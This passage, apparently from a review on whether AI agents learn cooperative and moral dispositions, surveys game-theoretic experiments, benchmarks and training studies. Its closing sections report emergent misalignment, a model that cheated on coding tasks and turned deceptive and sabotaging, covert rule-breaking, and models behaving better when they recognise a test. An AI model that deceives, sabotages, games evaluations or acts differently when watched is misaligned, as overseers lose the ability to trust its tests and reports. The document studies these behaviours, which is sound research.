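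Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. The first generation gave an average of 50% to 54% in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity. This is plausible, but even if initial generosity had no effect, the three most generous starts out of five would match the three successes one time in ten.

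In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer than in the version without it. Gemini agents used it in 14% and became much poorer.

It is also unclear how much selection contributed to Claude's success. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often wrote less generous ones. If a model's new agents always wrote more generous strategies than those survivors, generosity would increase even if the survivors were chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out this gap and adds a neutral condition, without selection, to its own experiment.

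### Aggressive and cooperative strategies in competition

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, separated selection from rewriting. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and had GPT-4o turn each one into a short program. For each model and style of prompt there were 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The attitudes then competed in a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations:

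1. Each of 12 players has one attitude and plays 1,000 rounds against every other player, drawing a strategy at random from those written for its attitude.
2. The simulation chooses one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff.
3. The copy replaces a player chosen at random.
4. The steps repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude.

With GPT-4o's strategies, aggressive players averaged 1.81 per round against each other, 2.09 against cooperative players and 2.26 against neutral ones. Cooperative and neutral players earned 1.55 against aggressive players and about 3 against everyone else. In a group with four players of each attitude, aggressive players average 2.08 and the others 2.47. In a group with eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, all three attitudes average 1.94. With no difference in payoffs, each attitude would be expected to take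 over in a percentage of runs equal to its starting share of the group. Aggressive players took over in 66% of the runs that started this way, close to their starting share of 67%.

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows how often each attitude took over when the researchers simply described the game and asked for a strategy. In the last column, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake.

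| Model | Equal start: aggressive | Equal start: cooperative | Equal start: neutral | Aggressive majority: aggressive | Same, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting share** | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **GPT-4o** | 14% | 53% | 33% | 66% | 59% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4% | 49% | 47% | 36% | 41% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 49% | 49% | 12% | 60% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 49% | 48% | 24% | 61% |
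| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 42% | 45% | 36% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 53% | 45% | 22% | 52% |

Neutral strategies did about as well as cooperative ones because they were nearly the same. When the models in the original study weren't asked for a particular attitude, they mostly wrote something close to tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that training models to match human values gave them this bias. But tit-for-tat is also famous for winning Axelrod's tournaments, and it would be a good choice for a selfish player in a match of 1,000 rounds. The bias shows that the models can cooperate in a long game, but not that they care about their partners.

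Aggressive strategies improved when the models criticised and rewrote their first drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive players then took over in 23% of runs that started from an equal mix, up from 2%, and in 59% of runs that started with an aggressive majority, up from 12%. However, the rewritten strategies earned an average payoff of 2.43 per round against each other, compared with 1.00 for the first drafts, so a takeover by them would leave the population far better off.

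The company that made a model does not reliably predict how the model behaves. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst in the donor game, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the newer models in the Moran process, and the two Google models also differed. Zúñiga Bolívar used only one set of strategies per model, so another set might give different results.

Cooperation seems to be harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis and colleagues tested three recent models in a public goods game and two other group dilemmas. When agents imitated high earners, selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups in all three games. Selection between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games when groups had four members. One likely reason larger groups cooperate less is that a tit-for-tat player in a pair punishes only the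 defector, whereas a member of a group of a hundred who stops contributing hurts everyone.

### Selfish, reciprocal and universal morality

Attitudes in a repeated game are a thin version of morality. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral*, placed language-model agents in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers, where they could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. An agent died when its health ran out or it reached old age. Children inherited their parents' moral type, which the prompt described:

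- Selfish agents have children but do not look after them.
- Kin-focused agents care for their family and treat everyone else as a means.
- Reciprocal agents care for those who show similar concern for others.
- Universal agents care for everyone, including the selfish.

Each run began with two agents of each type. For each type, the table shows how many runs ended with at least one survivor of that type after 80 steps.

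| Conditions | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plenty of food, types visible** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Scarce food** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Less time to talk before acting** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Types hidden** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents benefited from universal agents' help when food was plentiful and spent the surplus on their own children. Reciprocal agents did well when food was scarce by sharing with one another and excluding free riders. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and refused to help. Universal agents could not make this mistake because they helped everybody, and their behaviour was hard to misread.

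Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal morality does best when judging others is difficult. The hidden-type runs fit this conclusion, but reciprocal agents survived slightly more often when agents had less time to talk. Each condition had only four runs, so a lead of three to two is weak evidence. The evidence that selfish agents do poorly is stronger, since they survived in only 4 of the 20 runs. When food was scarce, some of them killed each other as competitors.

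This environment rewards teamwork by design, since hunting alone is dangerous. The agents are also playing characters, and selfish characters in human stories often come to a bad end. A model that has learned to continue such stories may make its selfish character fail in ways that a real selfish agent would have avoided.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and two papers reported that such models cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found that these models became free riders in public goods games, and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found a similar shift toward self-interest.

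*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay for Softmax, describes the same tendency in answers to a popular online poll. Everyone in a group privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise only those who pressed red live. Models that answered quickly often leaned toward blue, while models that reasoned at length, or had trained heavily on formal problems, more often chose red. These models often argued that pressing red guarantees survival whatever the others do.

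Agarwal thinks this argument is valid but dangerously incomplete, because it treats everyone else's choice as fixed. In a group of 100, everybody lives if 51 press blue, even if the other 49 press red, but if only 45 press blue, those 45 die. Red saves everyone only if all 100 press it, including children and anyone who misunderstands the question. Agarwal argues that models need practice among other agents to learn this kind of reasoning, and Softmax hopes its training will provide that practice.

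A switch from blue to red is weak evidence of selfishness, though. The poll resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma, since someone who presses red while most people press blue gains nothing by it. Someone who cares about others might still press red if they expect most people to do so, because pressing blue would then save nobody. Agarwal also cautions that small changes in the wording alter the models' answers.

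Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model that does not reason at length. In dilemmas played only once, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, and switching off Gemini's reasoning did not make it cooperative. The researchers speculate that this is because developers now train even quick-answering models on text from reasoning models. But they also told every model to maximise its own points, so the newer models may simply have followed that instruction more consistently than GPT-4o did.

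Reasoning models may also respond better to cooperative peers. In *SODE* (2026), making 40% of a society "resilient cooperators" improved the results of the reasoning models it compared, but not those of the models trained mainly to follow instructions. Without the resilient cooperators, reasoning models used more words related to defection when explaining their choices.

A reasonable explanation is that reasoning brings a model's choices closer to whatever the payoffs and its instructions reward. That means defecting in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but the same ability should lead the model to cooperate when the rules reward cooperation.

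### Rules under which selfish agents cooperate

CoopEval tests this by changing the rules of the games without changing the agents. Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of arrangement. The games include a prisoner's dilemma; a three-player public goods game; a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns; and a traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

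- **Repetition:** The same two players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, steady cooperation earns 10 on average and steady defection earns 7.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round but see a record of each new partner's recent behaviour.
- **Mediation:** Players may let a mediator choose their move. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting alone. If the partner does not delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting.
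- **Contracts:** Players agree in advance to payments that depend on their moves. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2. Defecting then earns 1 whatever the other does, and cooperating earns 2.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In theory, each arrangement can sustain cooperation among players who care only about their own payoff, though it can also be stable for everyone to defect. In practice, some arrangements worked much better than others. Contracts, mediation and repetition did fairly well, as described in the earlier discussion of selection among AIs.

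Reputation did far worse, recovering only 32% of the possible gain from cooperation, and 23% when players also saw how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had benefited from that kind of extra information in the donor game, but the models in CoopEval seemed to handle it badly. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. This is a serious weakness because agents will often deal with strangers.

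The models usually justified cooperating under these arrangements by their own gain. This reliance on self-interest is the main attraction of the approach, because it does not require every developer to build a kind agent. It also means that the cooperation may end if the rules are removed. Mediation needs a mediator that everyone trusts. Contracts need someone to enforce them and payoffs that players can transfer, which excludes payoffs such as a patient's recovery.

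### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Agents can also cooperate when it benefits nobody. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues had five models play a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, an average of 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it with a known probability.

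If the players reach the target by contributing equally, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 36 when the risk is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. The group therefore does best on average by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and by just reaching the target when it is above. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

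Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when there was no loss to prevent. The researchers then reworded the prompt neutrally and told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions per player.

| Model | No risk, original wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
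|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the goal was stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. A player who greatly feared losing everything might contribute 20 even at 10% risk, but neither fear nor concern for others explains contributing when there is no risk. Several models could also correctly identify which choice earned more at a given risk, yet they kept contributing the same amount.

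The models adjusted to their partners more than to the risk, but often badly. When five scripted partners contributed nothing, the target was out of reach, yet Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed about 30 units. Qwen3-235B also tended to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which could make a group that was exactly on course miss the target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but groups with five of them and one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Neither Qwen3-235B nor Grok 4.20 used a reasoning mode, so both the largest contributions and the most damaging lapses came from models that answered without one.

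Huynh and colleagues then simulated agents copying whichever model earned more. Within a group, the player who contributes less always ends up with more, as long as some savings remain, so in a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At 90% risk, groups of the selected models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed into random groups of six, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. An agent there also competes with members of other groups, so it can fall behind them by making its own group fail.

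This is consistent with the finding that larger groups become selfish, because here the population grew while each group stayed at six. According to Huynh and colleagues, Luis Celiktemel and colleagues also reported in 2026 that agents' prompts drifted into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

Most of these models did poorly by the earlier standard of whether a disposition responds to harm and need, because they contributed about the same amount whether disaster was unlikely or nearly certain. A care robot with a similar habit might give every patient the same amount of attention, however ill they were.

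### Familiar games and changes of wording

The prisoner's dilemma and similar games appear in many textbooks, so a model playing them may be repeating a known answer. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Willis and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by disguising the game as, for example, a trade negotiation, but the models still produced strategies from game theory. A better test would use unpublished games, which could come from the program that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used to generate a new game for every encounter.

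Wording is harder to control. In one of Willis and colleagues' disguised games, researchers could share findings with a colleague or hide them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for this game, but the refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues moved the same choice from academic science to commercial engineering. The payoffs had not changed, so the refusals depended on what the model associated with scientists and businesses. This might reflect real sensitivity to context, since people expect more openness from scientists than from competing firms. But an agent that stops refusing when the setting changes would be easy to misuse.

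## Do learned dispositions hold in new situations?

Outside an experiment, a disposition has to survive much larger changes than moving the same game from science to engineering. There are three kinds of transfer to consider:

- Transfer to new partners means that the agent behaves in the same way toward players it has never met, in a game it already knows.
- Transfer to new games means that the disposition appears when the payoffs or moves are different. Somebody has still listed the moves and put a number on each outcome.
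- Transfer beyond games means that the disposition appears where nobody has done either, as when a care robot has to decide whether a patient's silence matters.

A child who learns to take turns at one board game may also take turns with a new friend and at a different game, but still push ahead in the lunch queue.

### New partners

Most of the trained agents described so far played with the partners they had trained with. Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds, tests agents with partners they did not train with. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, explain its purpose with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot know whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, so they have to drive well in either case.

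A researcher first trains a group of agents together in one of the worlds, such as a version of the Cleanup game, then puts some of them into the same world with bots that trained separately. In Cleanup, for example, one bot cleans only when others do. The agents cannot learn during the test, so they rely on what they learned in training. In "resident" tests they outnumber the bots, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar bots are present. In "visitor" tests the bots outnumber them, which usually shows whether an agent can recognise and follow local customs.

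Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms in 21 worlds and more than 80 such situations. They trained a selfish version of each algorithm, in which every agent learned from its own rewards, and a prosocial version, in which the agents shared their rewards. They left the prosocial versions out of purely competitive games, where shared rewards would always cancel out.

In a stag hunt, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts when they played with their training partners. With unfamiliar partners, their scores fell closer to those of an agent that moved at random. They had learned only how to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. An agent that trains only with stag hunters has no reason to learn when to stop hunting the stag.

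The prosocial versions scored lower than the selfish ones overall, but in the cleaning game they were the only agents that did significantly better than random. Even agents trained directly against the test bots failed there, because they were selfish and nobody cleaned enough. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and concern for others according to the situation.

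These scores include only the tested agents' earnings, which makes the prosocial agents look worse than they were. The researchers also measured the bots' earnings, which were usually higher among prosocial agents than among selfish ones. The agents' tendency to benefit others had therefore transferred to strangers fairly well, while their ability to protect themselves had not. Someone who wants kind machines might be fairly pleased, but a company would soon replace delivery robots that gave way to every rival.

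Another Melting Pot test copies a single agent into every position to see what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. This exposes groups that depend on a fixed division of labour. Suppose two agents in a group of five always clean the river and the other three always pick apples. Five copies of a cleaner would keep the river clean but pick no apples, and five copies of a picker would soon run out of apples because none of them cleans the river. The original group has learned to cooperate, but none of its members could cooperate with copies of itself.

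In 2023 researchers held a contest based on four of the worlds. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which tested their agents in 51 situations they had not trained in. Eight teams scored higher than the best existing agents. This is progress, but some of the successful entries used hand-written rules. Such rules can work well with unfamiliar agents, but their success is little evidence of whether learned dispositions transfer. The organizers also designed the final situations to resemble 22 public ones, and teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 before choosing their final entries.

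### Language models among strangers

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a later version of the collection, assumes that agents already know the world in which they will be tested. The Concordia contest, held in 2024, changed the setting as well as the partners. Agents built on language models took part in stories, while a program called the game master decided what happened after each action. As Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe, the stories were variations on five situations:

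- Friends choose which pub to visit, though they prefer different ones and some may be closed.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants in a reality show talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote the surrounding program that controlled what the model remembered and considered. The teams could practise on public versions of the stories, but the final scores came from 14 versions they had not seen.

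The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent, and many did worse. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in stories that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in being more skilled at persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which in the strike story would mean working while colleagues gave up wages.

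Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public stories. Smith and colleagues think these agents may have fitted those stories too closely, so the low average does not necessarily show the limit of what language models could do. Gemma 2 is also a small, old model, and it sometimes wrote irrelevant text or lost track of its goal. Larger models might well do better, but teams would still have to test them on stories not used for practice.

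The contest measured skill at finding mutual gains, and persuasion, like the social understanding discussed earlier, would be just as useful to a swindler.

### Training a language model with moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) directly tested whether learned dispositions transfer to new games. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with moral rewards like those they had earlier given to Q-learning agents.

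| Reward | What the model learned from |
|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Its own payoff |
| **Utilitarian** | Both players' payoffs added together |
| **Deontological** | A penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round |
| **Selfish and deontological** | Its own payoff, minus the same penalty |

The last reward combines self-interest with a rule that penalizes the model for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains the model 2 if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects, so any penalty above 2 makes cooperation better when the rule applies. If the partner defected in the previous round, the model can defend itself by defecting without penalty.

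The researchers also trained a model on its own payoffs first and then switched to a moral reward, and the model unlearned its selfish strategy. This is encouraging for anyone who has to correct an agent that already behaves selfishly. But the method works with whatever reward the trainer supplies, so someone with access to a moral model could presumably train it to be selfish.

The model also used some of the moral strategies in four other games with payoff tables, although it had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma. At first sight, this suggests that it had learned a principle. A utilitarian has to recalculate the total payoffs in each new game, because the move that produces the highest total may change.

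However, a simpler habit could produce many of the same choices. In the stag hunt, the total payoff is also highest when both players cooperate, so a model that had learned only to pick the cooperative label would look like a utilitarian. Tennant and colleagues checked for this by swapping the meanings of the two labels after training. The selfish model then appeared moral, because it tended to keep choosing the label it had learned to prefer. When they left out the payoffs, the models' choices became more random.

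The swap shows that the selfish model learned, at least in part, to prefer a word. A person who always presses the left-hand button isn't generous just because that button happens to donate money to charity. Researchers could prevent this shortcut by changing the labels between training games, so that a model could score well only by reading the payoffs.

*MoralReason* (2025) raises a related objection, that the training was long and the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had generalised. It also criticises training that rewards only the final choice, and proposes training the model's moral reasoning as well. Better reasoning would make the model's choices easier to interpret, but would not guarantee that the model acts on it. The model that Baines and colleagues trained sometimes quoted its charter in its reasoning and then hired the profitable crew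 anyway.

A motive that applies to any payoff table should have a better chance of transferring. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses one based on Immanuel Kant's idea of acting only in ways that one could want everyone to act. An agent with this motive values a strategy at

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff if both players used the same strategy,

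where κ is the weight it gives to morality. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is better against a cooperator if κ is above 1/2 and against a defector if κ is above 1/3. The thresholds are the same as for the agents that expected similar partners to choose as they did, but the Kantian agent does not need that expectation.

The formula gives an answer in any two-player game where both players have the same options, so the principle can be applied to new games of this kind. A trained model may not apply it to an unfamiliar game, though. The principle also considers only the players' interests, so it would not stop two petrol stations from fixing prices at their customers' expense.

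### When morality and payoffs conflict

Real decisions rarely come with a payoff table, and the right choice often requires the agent to give something up. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) partly recreates such decisions by adding strong moral contexts to repeated games. Models had to choose between ethical conduct and their own interests or survival in the prisoner's dilemma and other games.

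No model behaved morally throughout. GPT-4o-mini had the highest morality score, while Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest. The models behaved immorally especially often in the prisoner's dilemma and when their opponents had behaved badly. All three models are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models, but the effect of bad opponents suggests a general problem with reciprocity.

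Suppose two companies hold their customers' medical records, and each could increase its profits by selling them. If one company sells, a tit-for-tat player running the other will sell too. This retaliation might persuade the first company to stop, but it also harms the second company's customers, who have done nothing wrong.

### Moral dilemmas without a partner

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 98 variations on the trolley problem. The agent is a robot that moves around a grid, where it can pull levers and push people. It earns 100 points for reaching a goal square, loses 1 point per step, and loses 100 if it is harmed. With these points alone, the robot gains nothing by saving anyone, since pulling a lever only delays it on the way to the goal.

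A separate measure scores the robot's conduct against a ranked list of norms. In one environment, a trolley kills five people if the robot does nothing. Diverting the trolley kills three others, and pushing a bystander onto the track kills only the bystander. One norm forbids causing harm by pushing someone. The other requires the robot to minimise deaths, and its score is 1 minus one-fifth of the number of deaths.

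The higher norm has a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. These weights give the three choices the following overall scores.

| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| **Divert the trolley** | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| **Push the bystander** | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The ranking settles the conflict, but the overall score can hide important differences in behavior. If avoiding personal harm ranks first, a robot that stands by while five people die scores almost the same as one that reduces the deaths to three. Anyone using the benchmark should therefore also look at the score it calculates for each norm.

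Rosen and colleagues report that standard methods for training safe agents showed important limitations. These methods let an agent pursue its reward while keeping specified measures of unwanted behavior below a limit, but a limit alone does not determine which norm the agent should follow when two conflict.

The robot's task is still easier than a care robot's, because its observations include where each person is, how many people are present and whether they have come to harm. An agent could do well by responding to these labels, even if it couldn't recognise an injured person in a photograph.

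### From games to ordinary work

None of these experiments trains an agent to cooperate in games and then tests it on ordinary work. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* comes closer because it also tests its trained models on self-driving car dilemmas and price setting. These tasks are more realistic than an abstract payoff table, but researchers still pose the problem and list what is at stake.

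A direct test would be to train one of two copies of a model to cooperate in games, then give both copies the same job, such as scheduling programs on a computer that several teams share. The researchers would count how often each copy took time that another team had reserved. They would also have to check that the trained copy had not become worse at the job, since a scheduler that runs few programs will rarely take reserved time.

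The agent would have to notice for itself that the scheduling problem was a social dilemma, that the reservation belonged to someone with a deadline, and that it could ask. Melting Pot and the Concordia contest suggest that agents have trouble even when only the partners or the story change, so there is little reason to assume they would manage this without further training.

### What further training does to cooperation

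A disposition can also disappear when further training changes the agent. After a language model learns to behave well in a game, developers usually go on to teach it programming, mathematics or a more agreeable style, and each round of training may affect how it treats others.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models at three stages of development. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on demonstrations of good answers, and after that on preferences or rewards. The study tested seven families of small models, with one model from each stage. Copies of the same model played one another in seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. The table shows average cooperation in five of the games when the models could see the last 40 rounds, with the payoffs that made cooperation most attractive.

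| Game | Base model | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game** | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| **Restraint in using a shared resource** | 68.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma with donations** | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% |
| **Joint project that needs enough contributors** | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

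The trained models cooperated much less in most of the games. The exception was the joint project, which resembles a stag hunt. In that game, a player does better by contributing than by staying out as long as enough others contribute, so the trained models remained almost as willing to cooperate when they had no temptation to cheat.

In the donation game, the base models' cooperation rate stayed between 53% and 54%, whether each unit a player gave up brought the others 2.4 units or only 1.1. Tossing a coin every round would produce about the same rate, so the base models' higher cooperation does not show that they were kinder. Some of the decline after training may therefore come from the trained models responding more to the payoffs.

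The effect of memory is harder to explain in this way. Liu and colleagues repeated the games with only the last two rounds visible. Showing the models 40 rounds instead of two lowered average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after training on preferences or rewards. Most of the difference from the base models had therefore appeared after the demonstrations. In six of the seven model families, cooperation fell more in the trained models than in the base model.

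One possible explanation is that each defection prompts another. If a model stops cooperating after a partner's lapse, this adds a defection to the partner's record of the game, and the partner stops cooperating too, much as two tit-for-tat players can get stuck retaliating after a mistake. A longer record retains older defections, which can still discourage cooperation.

The models did not seem to calculate what they would lose in later rounds. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave them the same invented records and told them either that this was the final round or that another round was 99% likely. In the public goods game, they contributed about 74% of the time in the final round and 73% when another round was likely. Yet in another test, which used records from real games, seeing past play reduced contributions even in the final round.

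Testing models on single decisions can also give a misleading picture of how they will behave over time. In the volunteer's dilemma, models given extra training on preferences or rewards volunteered about 3 percentage points more often than models trained only on demonstrations when they made a single choice, but about 7 points less often in repeated play. The single-choice advantage shrank or reversed in every family.

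The experiment shows that ordinary training can change cooperation considerably without anyone intending it. The change need not be permanent. In one model family, a later round of training in following instructions raised cooperation again, although the stronger effect of memory remained. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and none had been trained specifically to cooperate, so the result may not extend to larger models or to cooperative dispositions built on purpose.

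### Does good behaviour spread as easily as bad?

Training on a narrow task can affect behaviour far outside it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions about unrelated subjects, the trained model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including some that praised the idea of AIs ruling over humans. The original model almost never gave such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

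When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security lesson, the same code did not have this effect, so the code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

If bad behaviour can spread from programming to conversation, good behaviour might spread from games to ordinary work. It may spread less easily, though, perhaps because good behaviour is weaker evidence of an assistant's character than bad behaviour. Suppose an honest assistant writes secretly flawed code once in 100 requests and a malicious one does so half the time. A flawed answer is 50 times as likely to come from the malicious assistant, but a sound answer is only about twice as likely to come from the honest one, so it takes six sound answers to outweigh one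 flawed answer. If the malicious assistant writes sound code whenever it expects someone to check, sound answers don't help distinguish the two.

A selfish player would cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner in a long match, just as a kind player would, so thousands of examples of such cooperation won't necessarily teach a model to be kind. Examples in which the player gives up some of its own payoff to help and gets nothing in return would be more informative.

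The effects of good training sometimes carry over to new situations. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour corrected most of the emergent misalignment in a model. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs also helped in situations the documents did not cover, but they were much more varied than training on one game.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive and willing to sabotage work in other settings. Ordinary safety training, which used prompts resembling conversations, made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

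### When agents recognise a test

All the evidence about transfer assumes that an agent behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. This assumption is safe for the agents in Melting Pot, which have no concept of a test. A language model that has read about the prisoner's dilemma, the trolley problem and research on them may recognize a test and behave differently, so the assumption is less safe for such a model.

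In September 2025 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI reported training two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding important information. The training reduced these actions to roughly a thirtieth of their earlier rate in the researchers' tests. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and they misbehaved less when they thought so. Later that month Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

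A hypothetical example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could distort its results. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it thinks it is a test. If it recognises 30% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 14.3%. If further training teaches it to recognise 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 2.9%, although it still misbehaves 20% of the time in real situations.

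Apollo Research and OpenAI did not find that recognizing the test explained all of the improvement, and a model that mentions a test may be correctly describing an artificial situation rather than pretending to be good. Recognition could also make a model behave worse. A player that thinks the people on a trolley track are fictional has less reason to care what happens to them, so its choice may not show what it would do with real people.

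Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work. They can also sample what agents did after deployment, when there was no test to recognise. Sampling works well for everyday conduct, such as whether a scheduling agent respects other teams' reservations, but poorly for emergencies, because they are rare. A hospital robot that has learned not to interrupt may work for years before a doctor prepares ten times the correct dose in front of it.
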